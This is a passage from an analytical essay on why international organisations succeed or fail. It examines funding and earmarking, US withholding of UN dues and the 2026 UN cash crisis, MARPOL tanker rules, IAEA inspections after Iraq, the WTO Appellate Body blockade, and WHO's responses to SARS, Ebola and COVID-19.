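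### Dues, voluntary money and earmarks

A member state can influence an agency through its own contributions and through its votes on how to spend everyone else's. Dues give it the least control, because the governing body decides how to use them. Voluntary contributions give it more, even when they are core funding, which the agency can spend as it chooses within its mandate. Earmarked contributions give it the most. In *Tracking earmarked funding to international organizations*, Reinsberg, Heinzel and Siauwijaya describe a shift from core to earmarked funding over the past two decades.

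The political scientist Erin Graham argues in *Transforming International Institutions* (2023) that this shift changed who governs the UN system. Governments have to agree together on a programme funded by dues, and a small state has a vote on all of it. With earmarked funds, each donor in effect makes a separate contract with the secretariat, and the governing body still votes, but on a smaller share of the work. In Graham's account this happened gradually, through changes in funding rules that attracted little notice at the time.

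When dues made up less than a fifth of WHO's budget, even a unanimous vote of its governing body could direct little of the spending without the donors' cooperation. This limits what better voting rules can achieve. Even if majority voting stops one member from blocking a programme, donors can still decline to fund it.

Earmarking also seems to make projects worse. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked funding and the control-performance trade-off in international development organizations*, first studied the World Bank and then four other bodies, including the Asian Development Bank and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Using data on 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020, they found that earmarked funding reduced both cost-effectiveness and project performance. They argue that earmarks add to an agency's administrative burden because staff have to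 supervise separate funds and report on each one.

One reason for doubt is that donors may earmark money for harder projects, such as those in countries at war, which would do worse under any kind of funding. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, and it fits the research showing that tight control of field staff harmed results at foreign aid agencies.

Donors might go on earmarking even if all of them understood this. Suppose that ten donors fund an agency equally. Each donor gains 3 by earmarking, because it controls where its money goes. The extra paperwork from each donor's earmarking reduces the agency's work by 5, a loss the ten donors share equally. A donor that earmarks gains 3 and bears only 0.5 of the resulting loss, so all ten do it. The agency loses 50, each donor bears 5 of that, and each ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had earmarked. No donor in this example is a great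 power or wants the agency to fail. A rule that limited earmarking could leave every donor better off, so institutional design might cure this kind of failure.

### American withholding since the 1980s

The UN Charter obliges members to pay their share of the budget, so withholding dues is different from declining to make a voluntary contribution. The United States has nevertheless used its dues as a bargaining tool for about forty years. In 1985 Congress passed the Kassebaum–Solomon amendment, which capped American payments at 20% of the UN budget, although the country's share was 25%. The cap was to stay until the UN gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid.

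In 1986 the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors much more influence over its size, although the Assembly did not adopt weighted voting. Congress made a similar bargain in 1999, when the Helms–Biden Act offered to pay off part of the American debt to the UN in return for reforms and a smaller American share of the costs. The Assembly lowered that share to 22% the following year. In both cases withheld money led to new rules. Someone studying the UN's budget procedure today might classify the search for consensus as a feature of its design, although it resulted partly from pressure by a great power.

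Withholding has been less successful where Congress left no room to bargain. American law bars funding for any UN agency that admits Palestine as a full member, so the United States stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, when UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011. UNESCO lost its largest contributor, but Palestine remained a member.

The second Trump administration went further, giving notice of withdrawal from WHO on its first day in January 2025. The United States left a year later without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025, despite the condition Congress set when it approved membership. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to leave dozens of other international bodies, including the UN's main climate convention.

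### The UN's cash crisis

The UN's own shortfall came mainly from unpaid dues. The United States is responsible for 22% of its regular budget, which pays for its core staff, and China for 20%. In July 2026 the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, warned that it had no cash beyond August, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). By then, only 119 of the 193 members had paid for the year.

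By then the UN had already made large cuts. Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, gives the main figures:

- The General Assembly set the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before, and the UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January.
- The peacekeeping budget approved in July was $5.1 billion, a cut of 10%. In October 2025 the secretary-general, António Guterres, had already asked missions to spend 15% less and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel.
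- To cover its payroll in September 2025, the UN borrowed $250 million from its reserve fund. It then borrowed $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals.

The United States paid $827 million in September 2026 but still owed about $4.2 billion, more than $2.3 billion of it for peacekeeping. UN officials said it owed about 95% of the regular budget arrears. China owed $429 million in April but later paid its regular dues in full. Late payment still does damage because the UN must pay its staff every month, and China's money was also missing for part of the summer. China's delay caused a temporary shortage, while the American debt has lasted for years.

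A poor accounting rule made the crisis worse. When the UN did not spend its whole budget, it had to credit the difference to its members, even if it had underspent only because their dues arrived late or not at all. Members in arrears received credits too, so a member could get money back for savings that its own failure to pay had forced on the UN. Navarro cites an estimate that the credits would come to nearly $300 million for 2026. If the UN divides them in the same proportions as dues, about $66 million would go to the United States.

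This was a design flaw, and the General Assembly corrected it, at least for now, by suspending the rule on 30 June 2026. The Hitavada reports that Ramanathan gave his warning about August the next day. Three weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) still described the funding problems as severe. The suspension was worth at most about $300 million for the year. The September payment brought in $725 million for the regular budget, and the United States still owed that budget roughly $1.9 billion. Suspending the rule therefore helped, but much less than full payment by the United States would have.

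Navarro proposes further reforms, including a public calendar of what each member has paid and an end to credits for members in arrears. Both seem sensible, but neither is likely to have much effect on a government that does not mind people knowing it is in debt. Losing $66 million in credits is a small penalty for a country that owes $4.2 billion. The Charter takes away a member's vote in the General Assembly if it falls two years behind, but not its vote or veto in the Security Council, where the United States has most to lose.

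### Underfunding as a cause and as a weapon

Members can also underfund an agency without any great power forcing them to, so not every budget crisis is obstruction. WHO's dues fell to a small share of its budget while most governments, rich and poor, preferred to keep them low. As the earmarking example shows, donors who all want an agency to succeed can still fund it badly. In such cases underfunding is itself a cause of failure, and members can fix it by agreeing to pay more, as WHO's members began to do in 2022.

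The UN's crisis in 2026 is different because one member, the United States, owes nearly all the arrears on the regular budget. It can afford to pay, and The Hitavada reports that it was withholding money partly for ideological reasons. This counts as obstruction because it stopped the UN from carrying out work that its members, including the United States, had approved. Even so, Washington did not necessarily want every result. A government that withholds money to force reform may not intend to send peacekeepers home, but it has little control over what the UN cuts first.

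American critics of the UN can reasonably reply that a large contributor has the strongest reason to address the organisation's overlapping mandates and excessive bureaucracy, both of which Navarro acknowledges. The threats from Congress that preceded greener lending at the World Bank suggest that financial pressure can improve an agency, but those threats came with specific demands that the Bank could meet. Navarro objects that the current arrears are largely unexplained, and that hiring freezes and delayed programmes show little about an organisation's efficiency. The United States would be more likely to get particular reforms if it named each one and the payment it would make in return.

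Voluntary funding has also fallen. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, blamed the crisis on both unpaid dues and lower giving by major donors, according to allAfrica's *UN General Assembly President Warns of Deep UN Liquidity Crisis* (2026). Donors break no rule by giving less, so it would be odd to call that alone obstruction, although it may have the same effect on people who relied on the programmes they funded.

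### Agencies with other sources of income

The evidence is mixed on whether agencies with other sources of money cope better when a great power stops paying. The UN's regular budget comes almost entirely from dues, and when the American money stopped, the secretariat could only borrow from its own accounts and cut spending. WHO had many donors, and its remaining members agreed to raise their dues, yet it still cut its 2026–27 budget by about a fifth. UNESCO had more time to adjust. It had done without American dues for most years since 2011 and found other contributors, so the new American withdrawal, due to take effect at the end of December 2026, threatens it less.

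The World Food Programme is harder for Lall's theory to explain. It had strong allies, but the United States was by far its largest donor, and American aid cuts in 2025 forced it to reduce its operations. Charities can lobby a government on an agency's behalf, as they did over buying food locally, but they cannot easily replace billions of dollars. An agency may therefore need many sources of money as well as many partners. UNRWA persuaded other governments to give more after the American cut of 2018, but it was asking for much less.

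The IMF and the World Bank are better protected from this kind of pressure because they earn income from their loans and do not depend on yearly dues. However, the Security Council studies found political favours at both agencies, and both give their largest shareholders the most votes. Great powers may have less reason to withhold money from an agency they can already influence. If so, a new agency with its own income would be less vulnerable to withheld money, but its members would still have to decide how much control to give the states that supplied its capital.

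An agency that relies on dues could limit the share that any one member pays. If the American share of the UN's regular budget were 10%, a complete refusal to pay would cost the UN about $345 million a year instead of nearly $760 million. The other members would have to make up the difference every year, even when the United States paid on time, and poorer members might reasonably object to paying more so that the richest could pay less. A lower share would also give the largest member less reason to supervise the secretariat, although it might reduce that member's ability to demand favours in return.

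## Before-and-after comparisons of changed rules

One way to judge a proposed rule change, such as a cap on any one member's dues, is to look at what earlier changes achieved. Of the three comparisons that can separate the causes of failure, only the before-and-after comparison keeps the members the same and varies the rules. Three cases come fairly close to this: the treaties on oil pollution from tankers, the IAEA's inspections after it missed Iraq's weapons programme, and the WTO's procedure for trade disputes. The new tanker rules worked and lasted. The new inspection powers apply only in countries that accept them, and the United States eventually found a way around the new trade procedure.

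### Oil pollution from tankers

When a tanker delivers its cargo, some oil sticks to the tanks. Crews used to fill some tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out the others and pump the oily mixture overboard before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the oil left behind at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were dumping at least a million tons each year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

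Governments first tried to limit what crews could discharge. A 1954 treaty restricted the oil content of discharges within fifty miles of a coast. Much stricter amendments, agreed in 1969, took effect in 1978. They limited the oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage to one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity, or less than 7 tons for a ship that carries 100,000. Crews could comply without new equipment by collecting the oily water in one tank, letting the oil rise, draining off the water underneath and loading the next cargo on top of what remained.

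Governments added rules about equipment through MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships that they negotiated in 1973 and strengthened in 1978, working through the IMO's predecessor. It required large tankers to have one or both of two systems. Segregated ballast tanks keep ballast water away from the oil, and crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks by spraying them with the cargo itself. Owners of existing ships could choose either system. Ships built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

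The limits and the equipment rules applied to the same countries and the same ships in the same years. In 1994 Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, used this overlap to compare how well the industry obeyed each. Simmons and Steinberg (2006), in *International Law and International Relations*, reprinted the article, which gives these figures for large tankers in service at the end of 1991:

- Of those built in 1979 or earlier, 94% had at least one of the two systems.
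- Of those built from 1980 to 1982, 98% had segregated ballast tanks.
- Of those built after 1982, 98% had both systems.

Compliance with the discharge limits was much worse, although the data are poorer. Surveys by oil companies in the 1970s found that their own tankers were discharging about three times the future limit, and that independent tankers, which made up two-thirds of the fleet, were discharging about thirty times the limit. But the surveys stopped in 1977, the year before the limit took effect, so they cannot show how many ships later broke it. The US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the world's tankers were in violation in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. If those assumptions are about right, the gap in compliance between the two kinds of rule had narrowed considerably by 1989. Some of the improvement may have come from the new equipment, which left crews with less oily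 water to discharge.

From costs alone, one would expect the opposite result. Segregated ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, whereas careful handling of the waste could save up to $17,000 worth of oil. Crude oil washing, however, saved the owner about $9,000 a voyage. Among the older ships, whose owners had a choice, 89% had crude oil washing and only 36% had segregated tanks. Owners' commercial interests therefore partly explain the 94% figure. The best evidence that the treaty changed behaviour is that 98% of newer ships had segregated tanks, which no owner had a commercial reason to install.

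### Why the equipment rules worked

A tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years has three hundred chances to break a discharge limit, mostly far from any witness. Patrols that spotted an oil slick often could not tell which ship had left it. Inspectors could have caught offenders at the ports where tankers loaded, since a ship that arrived with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its waste. But those ports were in oil-exporting countries, which had little interest in marine pollution and might lose business to a neighbour that did not inspect. An oil industry official told Mitchell there was no record of anyone prosecuting a ship under the limit on total discharges.

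Punishment was also unlikely for discharges that authorities did detect. If a ship broke the rules on the high seas, the country that caught it had to send the evidence to the flag state, where the ship was registered. Flag states earn registration fees and risk losing them if they are strict. Fewer than 15% of these referrals led to a fine, and the average fine for an illegal discharge never exceeded $7,000.

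An owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rules had only one chance, when the tanker was built, and needed several other businesses to cooperate. A shipyard had to build the tanker without the equipment, a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) had to approve it, and an insurer had to cover it. Insurers would not cover an uncertified ship, and the societies had their own reputations to protect. Even if they all cooperated, any port state in the treaty could check the ship's pollution certificate and then detain the ship or turn it away. Detention cost several thousand dollars a day, and refitting a ship could cost millions.

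A few large oil importers could make this arrangement work without governments that had no wish to enforce the rules, because an owner whose ships could not enter the importers' ports would lose the most valuable business. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European states agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that entered their ports each year. All fourteen, including those whose governments had voted against segregated tanks, checked pollution certificates. The treaty also removed a legal obstacle to detaining foreign ships, since doing so over a purely national rule would have infringed the flag state's rights. No state detained a ship for lacking the equipment until MARPOL took effect in 1983, not even the United States, which had wanted the rule for a decade.

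Most experts agree that deliberate discharges fell after MARPOL, but Mitchell concedes that the equipment it required may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth.

### The American role in the tanker rules

American pressure had a lot to do with the adoption of the equipment rules. In 1972 Congress threatened to impose its own requirements on every tanker that entered American ports, and President Jimmy Carter's administration made a similar threat in the late 1970s. The 1973 conference approved segregated ballast tanks for large new tankers by thirty votes to seven, over the opposition of countries with big shipbuilding or tanker industries, including France, Japan, Greece and Norway. Many shipping states accepted the tanks mainly to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost more.

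Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, attributes the stronger treaty to a change of leadership. Britain, which led the early push for regulation, had moderate power and fairly mild environmental preferences. The United States, which replaced it as leader, had far more power, stronger environmental preferences and a long record of failed rules to learn from.

American power is a weaker explanation of why shipowners then complied. The United States built less than 5% of new tankers, registered less than 7% of the fleet and bought less than 20% of the world's oil imports. Japan had a larger share of all three and had opposed segregated tanks in both 1973 and 1978. If Washington had acted alone, owners would probably have fitted the tanks only to enough ships to serve the American market. Some would have fitted more, since a tanker is worth more if it can trade anywhere, but this seems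 unlikely to have produced 98% compliance.

Japan is therefore an example of a powerful state that ended up operating under a rule it disliked. The rule cost it money, most of which its shipowners paid, so the case is weak evidence of how a state would behave if a rule threatened its security.

### Nuclear inspections after Iraq

In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Iraq was a member, and the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002) notes that it outwardly met all its obligations until 1991. Inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these facilities occupied little more than a quarter of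 the site.

The inspectors were doing their job, which was to confirm that nobody had diverted the declared material. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and had little information that might provide one. PNNL, a US government laboratory that trains people in nuclear security, says the reports and access the agency received at the time did not equip it to detect undeclared activities.

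After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council made it accept far more intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, covered only material it had already reported, and a revised list still left out the sites it had built for its weapons programme. Iraqi personnel buried uranium enrichment equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy. According to the Federation of American Scientists, guards once kept inspectors at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and the Iraqis fired warning shots. Iraq had declared one site with nuclear activities, and the IAEA eventually found thirty, according to the Washington Institute.

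This is good evidence that bureaucratic pathology was not the main cause of the earlier failure. Many of the inspectors came from the same IAEA department as before, and they found the programme within months once they had better access. But their information improved at the same time. The agency planned its first inspections in May 1991 partly with material from member states, so the case cannot show how much access alone would have achieved.

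The IAEA had very little information about the programme before the war. The *IAEA Bulletin* mentions years of speculation in the press and says that national governments held what little else was known. If that is right, even inspectors with free access might not have uncovered the programme earlier. But the *Bulletin* is the agency's own magazine, and the agency had an interest in showing that nobody could have known.

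An agency's dependence on intelligence from governments also affects how much influence great powers have. Few governments can photograph another country from space or intercept its messages, and those that can will choose what to pass on. Stronger inspection rights make their tips more useful, because the agency can now act on them. This helps the agency find violators that a great power wants found, but does little about those the same power would rather protect. The agency also now has to judge whether tips are accurate.

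### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA began a reform programme called 93+2. It could introduce some measures under its existing agreements, such as asking for earlier notice of new nuclear facilities. Others needed a new legal document, and in 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model for one, the Additional Protocol. *Additional Protocol* (2021), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the protocol's aim as assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret work.

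Each protocol is a separate agreement between the IAEA and one state, so a majority of members cannot impose one on a state. States without nuclear weapons had already accepted inspections that the nuclear powers largely escaped, and some did not want another obligation. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for IAEA safeguards, and South Africa wants every state to join but accepts that joining is voluntary. A draft final document for an NPT review conference described concluding a protocol as each state's "sovereign decision."

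Most states without nuclear weapons have nevertheless brought an Additional Protocol into force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 188 such states at the end of 2024. Of these, 137 had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither.

These figures measure acceptance and are a poor guide to how many hidden programmes the protocol would catch. States with nothing to hide give up little by signing, so the members may be mostly states that the old system could have handled. Downs and colleagues found the same problem with high compliance in general. Many states outside the protocol have hardly any nuclear material, so not all of them are suspicious.

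A smaller reform had the same weakness. The IAEA excuses states with little nuclear material from most routine checks, and in 2005 its Board decided that the original terms of this exemption were a flaw in the system. But each state had to agree to the revised terms, and 15 were still on the old ones in 2024, according to IAEA figures. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those states are keeping their promises, which at least makes their refusal visible.

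The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises had good reason to support the protocol, because it mainly opened other countries to inspection. Their support was not enough in Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) lists Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010 that required Iran to ratify the protocol and meet other demands, most of which Iran ignored. None of the five vetoed these resolutions. Iran did give inspectors more information under the 2015 nuclear deal, which offered relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in May 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, according to a chronology by ABC 17 News.

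South Africa, by contrast, admitted in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and then invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme (SIPRI 2023). This was years before the protocol existed, so the agency could already see a great deal under the old rules if a government cooperated. If a government refused, the agency needed rights that only that government could grant, unless the Security Council imposed them, as it had in Iraq. The protocol probably helps most with states in between, which would not volunteer information but do not want to look suspicious by refusing to sign. Some proposals for an AI agency would copy this system.

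### The veto over trade rulings

Until 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute before an expert panel could veto the ruling. It could accept rulings that did it little harm and block the rest. It could also settle on better terms than the ruling gave it, because the winning country knew that it might otherwise get nothing.

The WTO's founders removed this veto. Members can now reject a panel's report only if all of them, including the winner, agree. Trade officials call this negative consensus, a term used in the US trade representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). The same rule applies to creating panels, except that the country facing the complaint can object once. The United States did this on 24 November 2026, when Brazil asked for a panel on additional American duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding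 additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, it will get its panel.

The United States had itself pressed for automatic rulings in the negotiations that created the WTO, because other governments kept blocking panel reports in its favor. Members also set up an Appellate Body of seven judges to correct panels' legal mistakes, which mattered more once the losing government could no longer block a bad report. But they kept the consensus rule for appointing the judges, so any member could still veto an appointment.

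This made little difference for about two decades. Then in 2017 the United States began refusing all new appointments, as RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* reports. The judges' terms ran out, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear an appeal. *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), dates the end of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019.

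Members can still appeal, although the appeals court has no judges. A report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so any country that loses can block a ruling indefinitely by appealing "into the void", which restores most of the old veto. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February 2026, after losing a case about tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. At that month's meeting, the United States also blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the court's vacancies. By November the proposal had been blocked 102 times and had 132 members as sponsors.

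### Overreach or obstruction

American officials blame the Appellate Body's judges, who they argue created obligations that members had never agreed to. According to the WTO, the officials had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The rulings they object to include Brazil's victories over American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees. In their account, the judges departed from their mandate, the members failed to correct them, and the United States used the only means it had left.

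This argument has some merit, because negative consensus made it almost impossible for members to reject a ruling they thought was wrong, and they can rarely agree to change the underlying treaty. A court in that position can drift far from the treaty before anyone can stop it. Stone's theory of informal governance predicts trouble here because the court gave the leading state no temporary relief.

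Even so, the complaint does not explain everything the United States has done. A government that mainly wanted more restrained judges could name the changes that would satisfy it and let the court work in the meantime, as Colombia asked on behalf of the 132 members. The United States answered in November that it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body while talks on reform continued. It also benefits from the paralysis, most obviously in the tax credit case, where if Brazil gets its panel and wins, the United States will be able to block that ruling too by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Overreach may well be why the blockade began, but it now seems to continue at least partly because having no court is convenient for the United States.

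This is also the clearest example in the three cases of what Lall calls time inconsistency. The United States wanted binding rulings when it expected to enforce them against others, and changed its mind after losing some important disputes.

### The substitute for the Appellate Body

Other members have built a replacement that the United States cannot block. The WTO's rules allow two parties to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. In March 2020, according to WTO Plurilaterals, 16 members used this provision to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), whose participants promise in advance to send their appeals to arbitrators. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that the MPIA had 62 participants by September 2026, including the European Union and its member states, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil. Arbitrators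 drawn at random from a pool of ten hear each appeal.

There have been few appeal awards so far. Pauwelyn (2023) wrote *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* after the first, and a note by the law firm Aceris Law followed the second, in 2025. The small number does not necessarily mean the arrangement has failed, because a government that knows it cannot escape a ruling has more reason to settle or accept the panel's report.

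The participants account for 60.4% of world trade, but the arrangement applies only when both sides of a dispute belong to it. If participants traded with every partner in proportion to that partner's share of world trade, only about 36% of world trade (0.604 × 0.604) would be between participants. The real share will differ, because neighbours trade more with each other. The arrangement limits the damage the United States caused, but it does not bind the United States or cover disputes with it.

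### Who can stop each rule from working

In all three cases the leading power wanted the new rule when members adopted it, so none shows that reformers can push a rule through against a determined great power. The IMO's history suggests that they often can't. American threats helped produce its tanker rules in the 1970s, and American pressure helped stall its carbon price in 2025.

What happened after adoption depended on whose cooperation each rule continued to need.

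| New rule | Who must keep cooperating | What an unwilling state can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanker equipment | Insurers, classification societies and a few large importers | Neglect its own inspections, but not open other countries' ports |
| Additional Protocol | Each state under inspection | Refuse to sign, or stop applying it |
| Appellate Body | Every WTO member, whenever a seat falls vacant | Block appointments until the court is empty |

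At the WTO, ending the veto over individual dispute reports did lead to blocking elsewhere, through the veto over appointments. This did more damage than blocking a single report, because it stopped all appeals and let any losing country escape a ruling. The tanker rules had no equivalent weak point, because each port state could enforce them without the others' agreement.

The WTO's founders could have let judges stay until members replaced them, or made a panel's report final whenever the court could not sit. Either rule would have defeated this blockade, though the United States could still have ignored rulings or left. A limited opt-out, such as letting a member reject a ruling in exchange for compensation, might have given the United States less reason to attack the whole court.

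Such protections are easiest to obtain while the great power still wants the agency to work. On 27 October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final. The change would need the consent of the United States, which would lose the protection from adverse rulings that the empty appeals court now gives it.

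## The World Health Organization across three epidemics

WHO's members also rewrote its rules in 2005, and the epidemics before and after that change allow a rough comparison. WHO handled SARS well in 2003 with little legal authority. In 2014, with more authority on paper, it took more than four months to declare Ebola an international emergency. In 2020 it took only a month to declare one over COVID-19, but most governments then did little for several weeks. Because the three diseases behaved so differently, WHO's speed and its willingness to confront governments are better measures of its performance than death tolls.

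### SARS and the 2005 regulations

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in late 2002. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to epidemics, dated from 1969 and by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty under them to report the new disease, and WHO had no clear right to warn the world about it. WHO also had reason to be careful, because member states had condemned its director-general for announcing a cholera outbreak in 1970 that Guinea had not reported.

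Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, led WHO in 2003 and took bigger risks. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, about a month after it first heard of the SARS outbreak. In April it advised people to postpone unnecessary travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing and Toronto. *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (Benvenisti 2020) argues that WHO has never had the authority its job requires, but presents SARS as an example of what it can achieve when it acts anyway. WHO gathered information from independent sources, sent teams of experts into affected countries, shamed China in public and gave it an ultimatum. According to Benvenisti, even supporters of WHO's leaders noted that those leaders were exceeding their mandate. The outbreak was over by July, after killing more than 700 people.

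Brundtland had already decided not to seek a second term, so she had less to lose than a director-general who needed governments' votes. Governments also had good reason to follow WHO's advice, since they were frightened and no other body could advise them as credibly on where it was safe to travel.

SARS pushed governments to finish revising the International Health Regulations after a decade of talks, according to the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's members requested during that pandemic. The new version took effect in 2007 and applies to any disease that could become an international emergency. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it if it meets at least two of four criteria: a serious effect on health, an unusual or unexpected cause, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade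 restrictions. WHO may use information from sources other than governments, and its director-general may declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts.

These powers came with restrictions that Brundtland had not faced. WHO must now consult the affected country and ask it to verify a report before acting on it. It may share the report with other governments only if that country refuses to cooperate and the risk is large enough. It normally has to reveal where its information came from, which Benvenisti thinks will discourage whistleblowers. Other governments don't have to act when WHO declares an emergency. If they close their borders against its advice, it can only ask them to reconsider.

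The restrictions came out of a conflict between rich and developing countries. Rich countries wanted WHO to have better information but little authority over their border controls. Developing countries wanted WHO to depend on information that they supplied, and to hold countries that blocked their trade to account. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a WHO scholar whom Benvenisti cites, found that governments agreed to restrict the director-general's autonomy only a year after most of them had supported the response to SARS. The 2005 regulations therefore gave WHO more formal powers but less freedom to act as it had in 2003.

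### The delay over Ebola

Ebola began spreading among people in Guinea in December 2013, and weak surveillance hid it for about three months. The main steps that followed were:

- **23 March 2014:** Guinea officially declared an outbreak. A WHO team arrived five days later.
- **8 April:** WHO officials told reporters that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had faced.
- **7 May:** WHO had by now sent 113 experts to the region. It had typically sent between two and five to earlier Ebola outbreaks.
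- **Mid-May:** The outbreak seemed to be ending, and Guinea's health minister gave WHO's governing body an encouraging report.
- **Early June:** Guinea and Sierra Leone recorded about 150 new cases in two weeks. Officials in WHO's African regional office recommended declaring an emergency, but headquarters in Geneva replied that this would damage relations with the affected countries.
- **Late July:** An infected man flew from Liberia to Nigeria and started an outbreak there.
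- **8 August:** Margaret Chan, then director-general, declared an international emergency after the expert committee's first meeting. There had been almost 1,800 cases.

The epidemic eventually killed at least 11,300 people, according to *World Health Organization and Emergency Health* (2016).

Chan, the director-general, appointed a review panel. The report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015) found that she and the secretariat had not made independent and courageous decisions in the early months. Experienced staff had sent warnings, but these either never reached senior leaders or had no effect on them. *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015), the report of a second group of experts, proposed ten reforms. Ashish Jha, a member of that group, called WHO's delay in raising the alarm the most egregious failure, according to *An indictment of Ebola response*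 (Harvard Gazette, 2015).

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel partly blamed the regulations, because they offered only a choice between a full emergency and none. It wanted an intermediate level of alert. But the lack of one is a poor excuse for the delay, because Chan could have convened the expert committee earlier without declaring an emergency, as Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) points out. She had done this nine times for Middle East respiratory syndrome, and the meetings had kept the disease on the agenda.

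WHO's regional structure may also be to blame. Its six regional offices are largely independent of headquarters in Geneva, and governments have resisted attempts to change this. *World Health Organization and Emergency Health* suggests that the country office in Guinea may have slowed the response. On the most important decision, though, regional staff were ahead of headquarters. The divided structure probably did more harm to planning. By early May, nearly 90 of the experts had gone to Guinea and only one to Sierra Leone, although the outbreak had begun close to Guinea's borders with both Sierra Leone and Liberia.

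Members had also cut WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises by 51% for 2014–15, and the staff of one important emergency department fell from 90 to 36. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel adds that WHO had no core funds for emergencies and that its resources had lost a third of their purchasing power since 2000. This helps explain why WHO could not run a large operation in three countries at once, but not why Chan waited until August to declare an emergency, which required very little money.

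Fear of governments better explains that. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel lists worries about challenging the affected states and damaging their economies. It also mentions the criticism WHO faced after declaring an emergency over swine flu in 2009, when the disease turned out milder than many had expected. This looks more like learned caution than a bad internal habit, because it followed punishment by member states, which rebuked WHO over cholera in 1970, restricted what it could do after SARS and accused it of raising a false alarm over swine flu.

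No great power was among the governments that played down the outbreak. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were poor and fragile states, but WHO needed their permission to work there, much as UNHCR had needed Bangladesh's. Other members made governments more reluctant to admit to Ebola cases. More than 40 countries imposed travel or trade restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which did serious harm to the countries that reported cases. Great powers share the blame for the budget and the regulations, but their obstruction is a poor explanation for the delay itself.

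### COVID-19 in January and February 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day from three sources, without a formal report from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about media reports, an online disease-monitoring service carried a translation of one such report, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan. WHO asked for more information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. It alerted all governments on 5 January.

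The Independent Panel's chronology shows that information came out slowly, although the panel praises the diligence of Wuhan's doctors and says that it did not set out to assign blame. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the entire genome by 2 January, but the public did not see a sequence until 11 January. On 20 January, Chinese experts publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's first mission to Wuhan began the same day, five days after Chinese authorities agreed to it.

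WHO's expert committee met on 22–23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. China locked Wuhan down on 23 January. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, then visited China. On 30 January the committee recommended declaring an emergency, and he did so that day. By then, 18 other countries had reported 98 cases.

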